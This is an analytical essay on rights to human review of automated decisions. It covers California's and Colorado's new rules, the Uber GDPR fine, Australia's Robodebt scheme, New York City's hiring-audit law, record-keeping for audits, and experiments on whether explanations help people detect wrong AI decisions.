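The United States has no general federal right to human review, but rules in California and Colorado are both due to take effect on 1 January 2027. California's apply only to systems that replace human decision-making or come close to it. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains, a system falls outside the rules if a human reviewer meets three conditions:

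- She knows how to interpret and use the system's output.
- She reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

California's privacy regulator settled on this definition after a long argument about what it should cover. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports complaints that an earlier definition could have covered spreadsheets, calculators and tools that merely assist people. The rules exempt most smaller businesses. A company must comply only if it has annual revenue of about $28 million or more, handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

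A business that the rules cover must let people either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. The business chooses which to offer. To opt out, the applicant must ask for a different process before she knows that the formula will refuse her, and she may not even know that the missed payment is on her file. An appeal comes after the decision, when she knows what she is disputing. Some job applicants get neither option, because the requirement doesn't apply to a system that only assesses how well people would do the job, as long as the system works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

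A separate California bill from 2026, SB 947, deals with employers who rely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. It follows a similar bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025.

### Colorado's definition of a meaningful review

In Colorado, a person can have a right to review even if an employee made the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when a system's output "materially influences" an important decision about employment, housing, education, lending, insurance, health care or public services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the result, for example by scoring or ranking people. Unlike California's rules, the act has no exemption for small organisations. In May 2026, it replaced the state's 2024 act on high-risk AI, which had not yet taken effect.

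After an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. The person can then have wrong data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. The applicant in the loan example could use this right to dispute the missed payment but not her score of 2. She could instead ask for "meaningful human review", which the lender must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

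The act sets unusually detailed requirements for the reviewer. The deployer must choose someone with the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and know enough about the output to understand its purpose, its limits and the main factors behind it. The reviewer must also not "default to the system output". This last condition is the hardest to check, because a reviewer who agrees with the system after careful thought may leave the same record as one who agreed automatically.

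The first draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, gave much more detail. The reviewer should, if feasible, be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. Upper management must not steer her, and she may not use AI to assist her. The deployer has 45 days to answer, with reasons specific to the evidence in the case. If possible, it should suspend the decision in the meantime, which would help someone facing eviction more than someone refused a loan.

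The draft also distinguished between a system that malfunctions and one that lacks relevant information. In one example, a property company refuses to renew a tenant's lease because of rule violations on her record. The system's data did not show that investigators had cleared her of some of them. Running it again would be pointless, so the reviewer has to consider her evidence directly. In another example, a store refuses a customer a credit card because of a low credit score. The reviewer only has to check that the system worked properly before confirming the refusal.

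The loan applicant could end up in either position. If she explained that she had missed the payment because she was in hospital, the draft would probably require the reviewer to consider her discharge letter. But if she wrote only that she disagreed, the reviewer could confirm that the formula had produced the right total and close the case. Her right to a real hearing would depend on whether the refusal letter had told her enough to make the right argument. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the rules by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, makes the general point that people need to know the grounds for a decision and be able to investigate them before an invitation to appeal is much use.

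One sentence in the draft treats a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful. This is a poor test because a reviewer who reversed decisions at random would pass it.

### The dispute over Colorado's rules

Business groups and consumer groups both criticised the drafts. They disagreed mainly about cases where an employee sees a system's output and then makes the decision. The department's October draft presumed that an output had influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker had reviewed it and it matched the result. The deployer could rebut this presumption with evidence.

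Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this presumption confuses correlation with causation. A well-trained reviewer and an accurate system will often agree, even if the reviewer ignores the system. Crenshaw argued that the presumption therefore "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it" and gives businesses less reason to involve people at all.

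Colorado's attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November with a different version of the presumption. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) is a recruiter's commentary that quotes the adopted text. It says the presumption applies if the output ranks, scores, classifies or makes a recommendation about a person and the deployer reviewed it before or while deciding. The quoted wording does not mention agreement with the result, but a decision that departs from the output counts as evidence against the presumption. The phrase that the Chamber disliked seems to have been removed, though the presumption may now cover more decisions than before.

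In one example in the adopted rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The rules presume that the score influenced the decision because the manager saw it. The employer can probably rebut this presumption by showing that the manager studied substantial other information and had the time, expertise and authority to reach an independent judgement, but cannot rebut it if the manager simply hired the candidate with the highest score.

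The presumption only determines who has to provide the evidence, so it is consistent with Crenshaw's correct point that agreement does not prove influence. A rejected candidate cannot know what the manager read or for how long, but the employer can keep a record of this, so it is reasonable to make the employer provide the evidence. A better objection is that employers might game the rule by overruling the system in a few unimportant cases, then using those as evidence of independent judgement when someone challenges an important one.

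Colorado presumes that the system mattered to the decision unless the deployer shows otherwise. If the deployer does so, the act no longer covers the decision and the person loses the right to a review. California has no such presumption, but in both states a sufficiently careful human decision leaves the person with no right to a second one.

In joint comments on the October draft, the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay welcomed the rules as a step forward but argued that deployers could use several provisions to evade their responsibilities.

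Businesses also objected to the cost of reviews. Ogletree, a law firm that represents employers, asked whether it would be commercially reasonable to reconsider every decision when an employer has turned down hundreds or thousands of applicants. The August draft listed factors to weigh rather than setting a number. These included the harm to the person, whether it could be undone, the deployer's size, the cost of the review and the availability of qualified reviewers. The draft required the deployer to show that a review would be unreasonable, and presumed that one was reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as housing. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules also set out when a company can decline a request. Because the right applies only on request, the burden on employers will depend on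 how many rejected applicants ask for a review.

The timetable was another complaint. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, warned in September that companies might have two months or less to find and train reviewers and give them access to the evidence. The Chamber had asked for at least a year. Companies got about six weeks between the adoption of the rules and 1 January. This objection is hard to dismiss, because a lender that assembles a review team that quickly may well produce the empty reviews the act is meant to prevent.

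Crenshaw also opposed naming each source of personal data and disclosing people's scores. The applicant has the better case on sources. If a credit bureau confused her with her namesake, she needs to know which bureau it was, not just that the data came from a credit bureau. The objection to disclosing scores is stronger, because a few applicants could compare their files and scores and reconstruct a formula as simple as the lender's.

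Few of these questions will reach a court soon. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and companies have 60 days to fix a violation. According to Staney, the adopted rules were not yet final in early December, and a court had paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

### How the laws compare

| Law | What triggers the right | Explanation owed | Who reviews | What the reviewer must be able to do |
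|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing, including a score that a lender draws strongly on | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data | A person acting for the deployer | Change the decision after assessing all relevant data, according to regulators |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Nobody, as the act gives no right to review | Not applicable, although overseers must be able to override the system |
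| UK, Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | A person acting for the deployer | Not specified |
| Platform Work Directive | A significant decision that an automated system made or supported | An explanation, with written reasons for suspensions and refused payments | The platform, within two weeks | Reply precisely in writing and correct violations |
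| California | A significant decision without qualified human involvement | The system's purpose, how it processed the person's data, its output and how the business used it | A human reviewer, unless the business offers an opt-out | Overturn the decision |
| Colorado | An adverse decision that an output materially influenced | A plain description of the decision and the system's role | A trained person whom the deployer chooses, if commercially reasonable | Consider primary evidence, and approve, modify or override the decision |

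Suppose an employee of the lender looks at the applicant's score and file for a minute and then refuses her. She would have a good claim to review in Colorado, because the employee saw the score and the lender would struggle to prove that the employee judged the case independently. In California, her claim would depend on whether one minute was enough to analyse the relevant information. In the EU, she would have to show that the employee's involvement was a formality or that the lender drew strongly on a score. If the employee had spent an hour on her case and refused her, most of these laws would give her no right to a second opinion.

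### Uber's automatic suspensions

The largest penalty for leaving people out of such decisions came from the Netherlands. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers' accounts when it detected signs of possible fraud or when their customer ratings were too low. If a driver's ratings stayed low, it blocked the account permanently. Blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber.

The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French data protection authority through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group. The French authority passed the case to its Dutch counterpart because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the events took place between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions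 in violation of the GDPR and had not told drivers enough about them. It fined the company €824,990,000.

In August, Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* that the fine was the second largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States, in a case that arose from the same complaints.

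Uber called the latest fine disproportionate and has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company told reporters that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions, and that it no longer closes accounts permanently through automated systems alone. That does little to answer a case about what Uber did before 2023. The Dutch authority accepts that Uber has stopped the violations.

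Involving a person in a decision may not be enough to satisfy the GDPR. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered complaints from drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found that their part in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

The French drivers might have had no claim under Colorado's act. It covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, and companies like Uber usually treat their drivers as self-employed. It also excludes some technology for preventing fraud, and fraud was one of the reasons Uber blocked accounts. The Platform Work Directive has neither gap, and it would have required a human to decide on each suspension and give the driver written reasons.

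Even in Europe, the drivers waited a long time. The fine came eight years after the earliest events in the case. The money from a fine goes to the state, so drivers must claim compensation for lost earnings separately. A prompt review by someone with the power to unblock an account would have helped most of them more than the fine, but it took two regulators and a human rights group to establish that Uber should have involved a person.

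## The view that institutions, not individuals, should do the checking

A reviewer with authority can correct one decision, but only if someone requests a review. Supporters of institutional checking think this puts too much of the burden on individuals. They want regulators, auditors, ombudsmen and courts to look for a system's faults whether or not anyone complains.

### Faults that one person cannot see

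Suppose a lender refuses loans to 30 percent of men and 45 percent of women with similar finances. Every refused woman gets a letter that accurately explains her own score, but no letter mentions the difference in refusal rates. Someone has to compare thousands of decisions to find it.

One of Edwards and Veale's main arguments in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) is that institutions, not individuals, should check automated decisions. They point out that data protection law gives rights to individuals, whereas the harm usually comes from how a system classifies groups. They reviewed well-known cases of algorithmic harm and concluded that the GDPR would often have done little for the people affected. This was partly because the law was unclear, and the EU Court of Justice has since clarified some of it. But even with a clearer right to an explanation, a woman refused a loan wouldn't learn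 how the lender treats men.

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, worry that a right to an explanation could give people false reassurance. People routinely consent to privacy policies that mean nothing to them, and the right could become just as empty. They call this illusion of a remedy the "transparency fallacy". They would rather see better systems from the start, with impact assessments and certification, and give regulators and campaign groups the means to review a whole system.

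This is a good reason not to rely on explanations alone, but it doesn't justify dropping them. If the lender has confused an applicant with someone who has the same name, comparing its decisions for men and women won't reveal the mistake.

Appeals also put the work of checking on the people affected by a decision. Finding old payslips and writing an appeal take time, health and confidence, and people who depend on public benefits are often short of all three. Australia's Robodebt scheme left hundreds of thousands of them to find the government's mistakes.

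### How Robodebt invented debts

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process to look for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the process used annual income figures from the tax office. It spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each one, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains.

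Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the tax year and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she claims a benefit and correctly reports no earnings. In this simplified version of the real rules, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

- Annual income: 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000
- Assumed income per fortnight: 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000
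- Benefit due on that income: 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50
- Supposed overpayment: 13 × (500 − 50) = A$5,850

She owes nothing. Her case resembles that of Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for the first half of a tax year and claimed a student payment only in the second half.

Such cases were common. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford reported on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy site, that few recipients with earnings had a stable income all year. The share was under 3 percent for those on youth payments, about 5 percent for those on the main unemployment benefit and no more than 10 percent for parents. Most of the others had fortnights when their income differed from their average by over A$200.

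The agency did not have to show that anyone had under-reported income. It asked recipients to explain the discrepancy, and if they did not, it calculated a debt from the assumed income. Some reviews went back to 2010–11, so people needed evidence of what they had earned in particular fortnights years before. According to a summary of the later royal commission's report that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released, about 60 percent of the 2,600 recipients in a pilot did not respond, far more than officials had assumed, but the government still went ahead.

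Some people could not reply because of disability, disadvantage or distress, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes. Disputing a debt did not always stop the demands. Barnold Law (2022) reproduces evidence to a Senate committee about a welfare client with a brain injury who kept getting demands by phone while her debt was under review. Officials first said the calls were probably a scam, but later admitted that their own computer was making them and that nobody could override it.

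According to Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved compensation in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some recipients did owe money once officials recalculated their debts properly. Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

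In a comparable Dutch scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters and used a risk model that counted foreign nationality against them.

### Why winning an appeal changed so little

Recipients could appeal for free to a tribunal that could remake the decision, and some won. In 2017, the tribunal member Terry Carney ruled five times that debts based on averaging were unlawful. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that he sat in the tribunal's first tier, where hearings are private and decisions are unpublished. Lawyers for later recipients therefore had no way to find his rulings and cite them.

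The government neither changed its method to follow these rulings nor appealed to get a public answer from a court. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the royal commission's finding that the two departments involved had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions or noticing the legal principles in them. The person who appealed got a fair hearing and a binding result, but the ruling didn't help anyone else.

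Other institutions failed too. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, but the proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging. The Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and concluded that the system complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one senior official intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal and another intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

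The scheme ended only after Amato took her case to the Federal Court and the government's most senior legal adviser told it that aspects of averaging were unlawful. Her individual challenge mattered because it was in open court and the government had to answer it. Robodebt is therefore strong evidence against relying on private appeals, but it gives little reason to trust existing watchdogs to do better.

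Australian ministers had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. AAP's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* puts the eventual cost at more than A$2.4 billion.

Australian agencies may not have fully learned the lesson. The Ombudsman examined four of them in 2024 and found that most had no agency-wide approach to improving their decisions after tribunal cases. It recommended quarterly reports to senior staff on how often the tribunal overturned decisions and on cases that settled. That October, the Department of Social Services announced that it would review another set of debts using its own reading of the law, although a tribunal ruling in August had cast doubt on its method.

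### Proof before deployment

Governments often allow a risky algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues against this approach because people often cannot do the overseeing that the policies expect, and because the requirement lets agencies and vendors shirk responsibility when an algorithm does harm. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes one of his reasons, that overseers have "many cases to review" on a tight schedule.

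Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and produce empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

An agency could test its staff by giving them a few hundred old cases, some with planted errors, and as much time as they would have in practice. If staff missed most of the errors, the agency could not count them as a safeguard and would have to change the procedure or give up the algorithm. However, staff may be more careful when they know they are being tested, and the agency would need to repeat the trial after major changes to the system.

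The public approval stage is less reassuring. Robodebt came out of a political campaign against welfare cheating, and a majority may approve a system that burdens an unpopular minority. Still, officials justifying Robodebt publicly would have had to defend averaging incomes, and anyone who had done casual work could have seen the problem. But the proposal depends on officials telling the truth, and these officials had hidden the averaging from their own Cabinet, so outsiders need records they can check themselves.

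### What to write down

Cobbe, Lee and Singh, in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), take their approach from administrative law, in which courts examine how an official reached a decision as well as the result. They argue that explanations of a model leave out most of what a regulator needs, because an automated decision begins before anyone runs the model and has consequences afterwards. They propose that organisations make their systems reviewable by keeping suitable records at every stage, from commissioning the system and choosing its data to using it and investigating complaints.

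Robodebt shows why the early stages matter. An explanation of the debt in the example would have been accurate: the system divided A$26,000 by 26. The fault was in the decision to use that rule, and the most damaging evidence was the legal advice from 2014.

For each individual decision, the basic document is the decision record. The lender's might contain these fields:

| Field | What it lets an auditor test |
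|---|---|
| Case number, date and time | Whether any cases are missing and whether the lender met its deadlines |
| Each input and where it came from | Whether the data were right, and which credit bureau supplied a wrong entry |
| Version of the model, its settings and the cut-off | Whether the lender used the approved model and treated applicants on the same day alike |
| Score or other output | Whether the system calculated correctly and how often staff depart from it |
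| Reasons for the decision, and the letter sent | Whether the applicant received the real reasons |
| Who reviewed the case, what they read, for how long and what they changed | Whether the review was more than a formality |
| Appeal, correction and final result | Whether people who won got the loan, and whether the lender fixed similar cases |
| Later repayment, if the lender approved the loan | Whether the predictions were accurate |

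In the comment that Contestability published on Colorado's rules, Thornhill distinguishes the factors that produced a system's output from the organisation's reasons for acting on it. If an employee refuses a loan because of a low score and an unexplained gap in employment, the record should include both. Thornhill also wants deployers to record what a reviewer considered at the time, since a reviewer who reconstructs her reasons after a complaint has a motive to improve them.

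An auditor who wants to test for discrimination also needs to know applicants' sex or ethnicity, which many lenders avoid collecting. The lender could store this information separately, where auditors can use it but the staff and software that make decisions cannot.

### Replaying old decisions

If the lender keeps every version of its model, an auditor can run the applicant's stored data through the version used to refuse her and should get the same score of 2. A different score means that the record is incomplete or someone has altered it. The auditor can then correct the missed payment in the data, which raises the score to 5.

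Replay is even more useful after the lender finds a fault in the formula. The lender can then run the corrected formula on every past refusal and contact the people it should have approved, including those who never complained. But replay cannot show that a rule is sound, since replaying the Robodebt calculation would produce the same A$5,850 every time.

Language models make replay harder, because the same input can produce different outputs and a supplier may withdraw the version that the lender used. The lender would need to save the full instructions, any documents the model used, its settings and its original output. If the model is still available, an auditor could then run the case many times to see how often the answer changes.

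A deployer that expects a lawsuit may be tempted to edit its records. In a tamper-evident log, the software calculates a short code, or hash, from each entry and includes it in the next one. If someone later changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 501. The deployer could still rewrite every entry from 500 onwards, so it should send the latest hash to an outside body every day. These measures help reveal changes to existing entries, but they cannot prevent the deployer from recording a false entry.

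The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that people can trace how a system has worked and spot risks. Developers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise, and banks keep them as part of their records under financial services law. For credit scoring and hiring, these duties are now due to take effect in December 2027, along with the act's other main requirements. They also cover less than the table above, since the act does not list what most systems' logs must contain. A deployer could keep adequate technical logs without recording what a reviewer read.

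Six months is short, since the lender may not know for years whether its predictions were right. American lenders already have to keep most consumer applications for 25 months. But keeping a detailed file on everyone who ever applied for a loan puts their privacy at risk. A reasonable compromise is to keep full records until the deadlines for appeals and lawsuits have passed, and after that only what auditors need, without names.

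People outside the organisation must also be able to read the records. An applicant should be able to see her own, and a regulator should be able to see all of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended letting independent experts examine the rules and algorithms behind automated government decisions, and considering a body to monitor and audit such systems. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026), the member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for a law to govern such systems.

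### Who does the audit

A deployer's own staff usually have full access to the system and can fix a fault before it harms anyone, but managers can suppress their report. A commissioned auditor is an outsider, but the deployer chooses and pays the firm and often decides what it may examine. Fully independent auditors, such as regulators, journalists or university researchers, have less reason to please the deployer, but those without legal powers may have to test the system from outside by sending it invented applications.

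New York City has tried to require commissioned audits through Local Law 144, one of the first laws in the world to mandate independent bias audits, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. The city's commissioner, Mayuga (2025), told a council committee that employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit. The auditor must have had no part in making or using the tool, but the employer can pay for the audit.

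The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. Suppose it selects 100 of 200 men (50 percent) and 70 of 200 women (35 percent). The impact ratio for women is then 35 ÷ 50 = 0.70. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, a ratio below 0.80 suggests possible discrimination. The law does not require an employer to stop using a tool with a lower ratio.

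Few employers seem to have published audits. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that strongly influence the decision, and employers decide whether theirs do.

The latest official review of the city's enforcement is an audit the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. These were possible breaches of the law's requirements, so their number doesn't measure how many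 hiring tools discriminate.

The city had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. When investigators made 12 test calls to its complaint line, operators directed three of them correctly. To complain, applicants also had to know that software had rejected them. In a statement that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished, the Comptroller's office said that applicants are often unaware of this, and that the city struggled to identify violations when employers did not disclose their tools. New York had created an institutional check that relied on individual complaints. The city has agreed to do more reviews of its own.

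### Averages and rituals

Advocates of individual rights object that audits like New York's measure only averages. An employer that chose candidates at random would get impact ratios close to 1, although it would turn away many of the best ones. A tool could also select men and women at equal rates while rejecting everyone with a six-month gap in their CV, including people who had been seriously ill. The audit would not show this because it does not count these candidates as a separate group.

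Auditors can learn more by using finer categories, such as comparing older women with younger women or disabled applicants with others, but the groups soon become too small for reliable conclusions. If a tool selects one of four applicants in some group, nobody can tell whether that is bias or chance. Auditors can instead pick individual refusals at random and investigate each one thoroughly. This is expensive, but it can uncover a mistaken identity or a hospital stay that no comparison of groups would show.

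Audits can also become a ritual. The accounting scholar Michael Power, writing about audits in general, warned in *The Audit Society* (1997) that organisations learn to produce whatever the auditors check, and everyone takes comfort from the paperwork. A New York employer can publish the same poor ratio every year without changing its tool.

The danger is real, but its extent depends largely on how the audit works. An audit would be harder to ignore if a poor result obliged the employer to justify the tool or stop using it. A regulator could choose the auditor and charge the employer for the work. It could also repeat some audits itself, much as the Comptroller rechecked the 32 companies. None of this would catch faults that neither the auditor nor the records had a category for, and the people affected are often the first to notice such faults.

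### Complaining together

When people complain as a group, they can share the cost and compare their cases. Three Italian unions sued the delivery company Deliveroo over a system that ranked riders and gave the top ones first choice of working hours. Riders lost points for missing a session they had booked or cancelling it late. In December 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that this was discriminatory, because the system treated riders who were ill or on strike the same as those who just hadn't turned up. It awarded the unions €50,000. The loan applicant who missed a payment while in hospital had the same complaint, but the unions could challenge the rule itself.

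The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf, and member states may allow these organisations to act without being asked. French Uber drivers complained through a human rights group.

Joint action still leaves individuals with some of the work. After Robodebt, six people represented everyone in a lawsuit that settled for about A$112 million in 2021. The new settlement that Beach approved in June 2026 added A$475 million in compensation, but recipients had to register for a share. SBS reports that about 125,000 did. They can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or try to prove larger losses and wait. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected date of the first payments for individually assessed losses.

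The second settlement depended on the royal commission, which made thousands of documents public, including many that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. Individuals and their lawyers could not have forced the release of most of this material on their own.

An ombudsman can investigate without a complaint, but usually has to persuade an agency to act and relies on it for information. In 2017, officials gave the Australian Ombudsman the 2014 legal advice and falsely said it concerned a different proposal. According to the royal commission, they deliberately withheld the instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown this was untrue. The commission recommended a legal duty on officials to assist the Ombudsman, a stronger power to obtain information and a log of every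 communication during an investigation.

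## Whether explanations help people recognise a wrong decision

An applicant can use a refusal letter to challenge a mistake only if the letter helps her recognise it. Otherwise she may follow advice she doesn't need, or accept a refusal she could have overturned.

Most experiments on whether explanations help people spot a system's mistakes have studied people who use its advice, not people affected by its decisions. The difference matters because someone refused a loan, for example, wants the decision to be wrong and knows things about herself that the lender doesn't.

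### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Researchers who test explanations measure at least four things. Understanding means knowing how the system behaves. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) measures it by having people practise on 20 cases with explanations, then predict how an AI will classify 20 more. Perceived fairness is people's rating of how fair the decision or procedure is, and trust is their willingness to rely on the system. Accuracy in spotting errors means accepting the system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Researchers can measure this only if they know which answers are right.

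An explanation can improve people's understanding of a decision, their sense that it is fair and their trust in the decision-maker without helping them recognise that the decision is wrong. For example, a loan applicant may understand that a missed payment lowered her score by three points, think the rule is fair and trust the lender, but wrongly assume that she forgot a payment and so not notice the error in her record.

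Many studies measure only self-reports. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations that a language model wrote for charts of AI decisions raised people's ratings of their understanding and trust. Each extra point of perceived understanding was associated with about 0.68 points more trust. These ratings can't show whether people also came to trust wrong decisions.

### People who use a system's advice

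In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates eight science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them. Each problem came with an answer from a language model, and half the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they judged an answer correctly. The five groups of 25 participants saw different explanations.

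| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| The full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% |

The one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while arguments for and against led them to accept fewer wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that ordinary explanations create false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But by that definition, false trust was highest in the group without explanations, at 47 percent, compared with 41 to 44 percent in the others. Each group made only about 200 judgements, so even the largest gap in accuracy, about seven percentage points, could be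 due to chance. The two-sided explanation is promising but needs a larger trial.

A bigger experiment found no benefit from explanations. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess eight factual claims with help from an AI whose verdicts were wrong half the time. For each claim, participants could use the verdict or ask for more research. Those who saw reasons for the verdict used 39 percent of the wrong verdicts, compared with 32 percent for those who saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty and 36 percent for those who saw only the verdict and a percentage for its certainty. These differences were not statistically significant.

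People still rated the two kinds of reasons as more helpful than the bare verdict (3.9 and 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3), although their trust in the system did not differ significantly. Everyone could also open the two documents behind each verdict. Of the people who saw no reasons, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 percent of the others. Those who saw no reasons may have compensated by reading more, but the experiment can't show how much the documents helped, because every group had access to them.

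*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested the same people before and after they saw an explanation of an AI's answer to a visual puzzle. When the AI was wrong, they solved about 34 percent of the puzzles both before and after. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 65 to 62 percent. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

There is some evidence on the other side. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) had people without expertise decide whether to grant parole, with and without an AI's recommendation. It reports that fairness explanations made the decisions fairer. But people can treat groups more equally without getting better at spotting wrong recommendations about individuals.

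A 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern. Explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI, whether it was right or wrong. People working with the AI sometimes did better than either could alone, but this also happened when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence level.

### People whom the decisions affect

Experiments from the decision subject's perspective have mostly measured perceived fairness. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) told 267 people that a bank had refused a loan to a fictional applicant called Kim. They randomly varied whether Kim got an explanation, whether an employee checked cases in which the system had low confidence, and whether Kim could contest the refusal. The explanation gave the weight of each piece of information and several counterfactuals.

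Explanations made people think the bank had informed Kim more fairly, and accounted for 22 percent of the variation in those ratings that other factors did not explain. The chance to contest the decision improved ratings of the procedure, and accounted for 14 percent of the variation in them that other factors did not explain. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either rating. Even with an appeal, people tended to disagree that Kim had a voice in the process. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 or −0.65, depending on the type of appeal.

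Participants in the experiment did not have to judge whether the refusal was wrong, and the researchers never said whether Kim would have repaid. A bank could therefore get the same improvement in perceived fairness by explaining a mistaken refusal. In a preliminary study, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people which explanations would best help someone contest a refusal. The most popular choice combined weights and counterfactuals, but the researchers did not test whether it helped.

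People can judge fairness by whether they agree with the result. In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), one participant called an algorithm's classification of a job-seeker fair because "I was of the same opinion". Participants who had more trouble understanding the system gave less detailed assessments of its fairness.

In *Better Together*, Schmude and colleagues (2025) gave 43 people without AI expertise a set of 36 questions and answers about a system that scores job-seekers. Participants used these in interviews and focus groups to decide whether a public agency should adopt the system. This format suits public debate about a system, but the study had no comparison group without explanations, and deciding whether to adopt a system is a different task from finding a mistake in one's own case.

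People may want explanations and appeals for reasons other than finding errors. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), 1,919 American job-seekers each chose eight times between two hiring systems that differed in error rate, explanation, appeal and other features. Their choices did not fit the theory that they valued appeals only for correcting mistakes. Being heard may be valuable in itself, so the popularity of an explanation or appeal is poor evidence that it catches errors.

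### Accurate explanations that disagree

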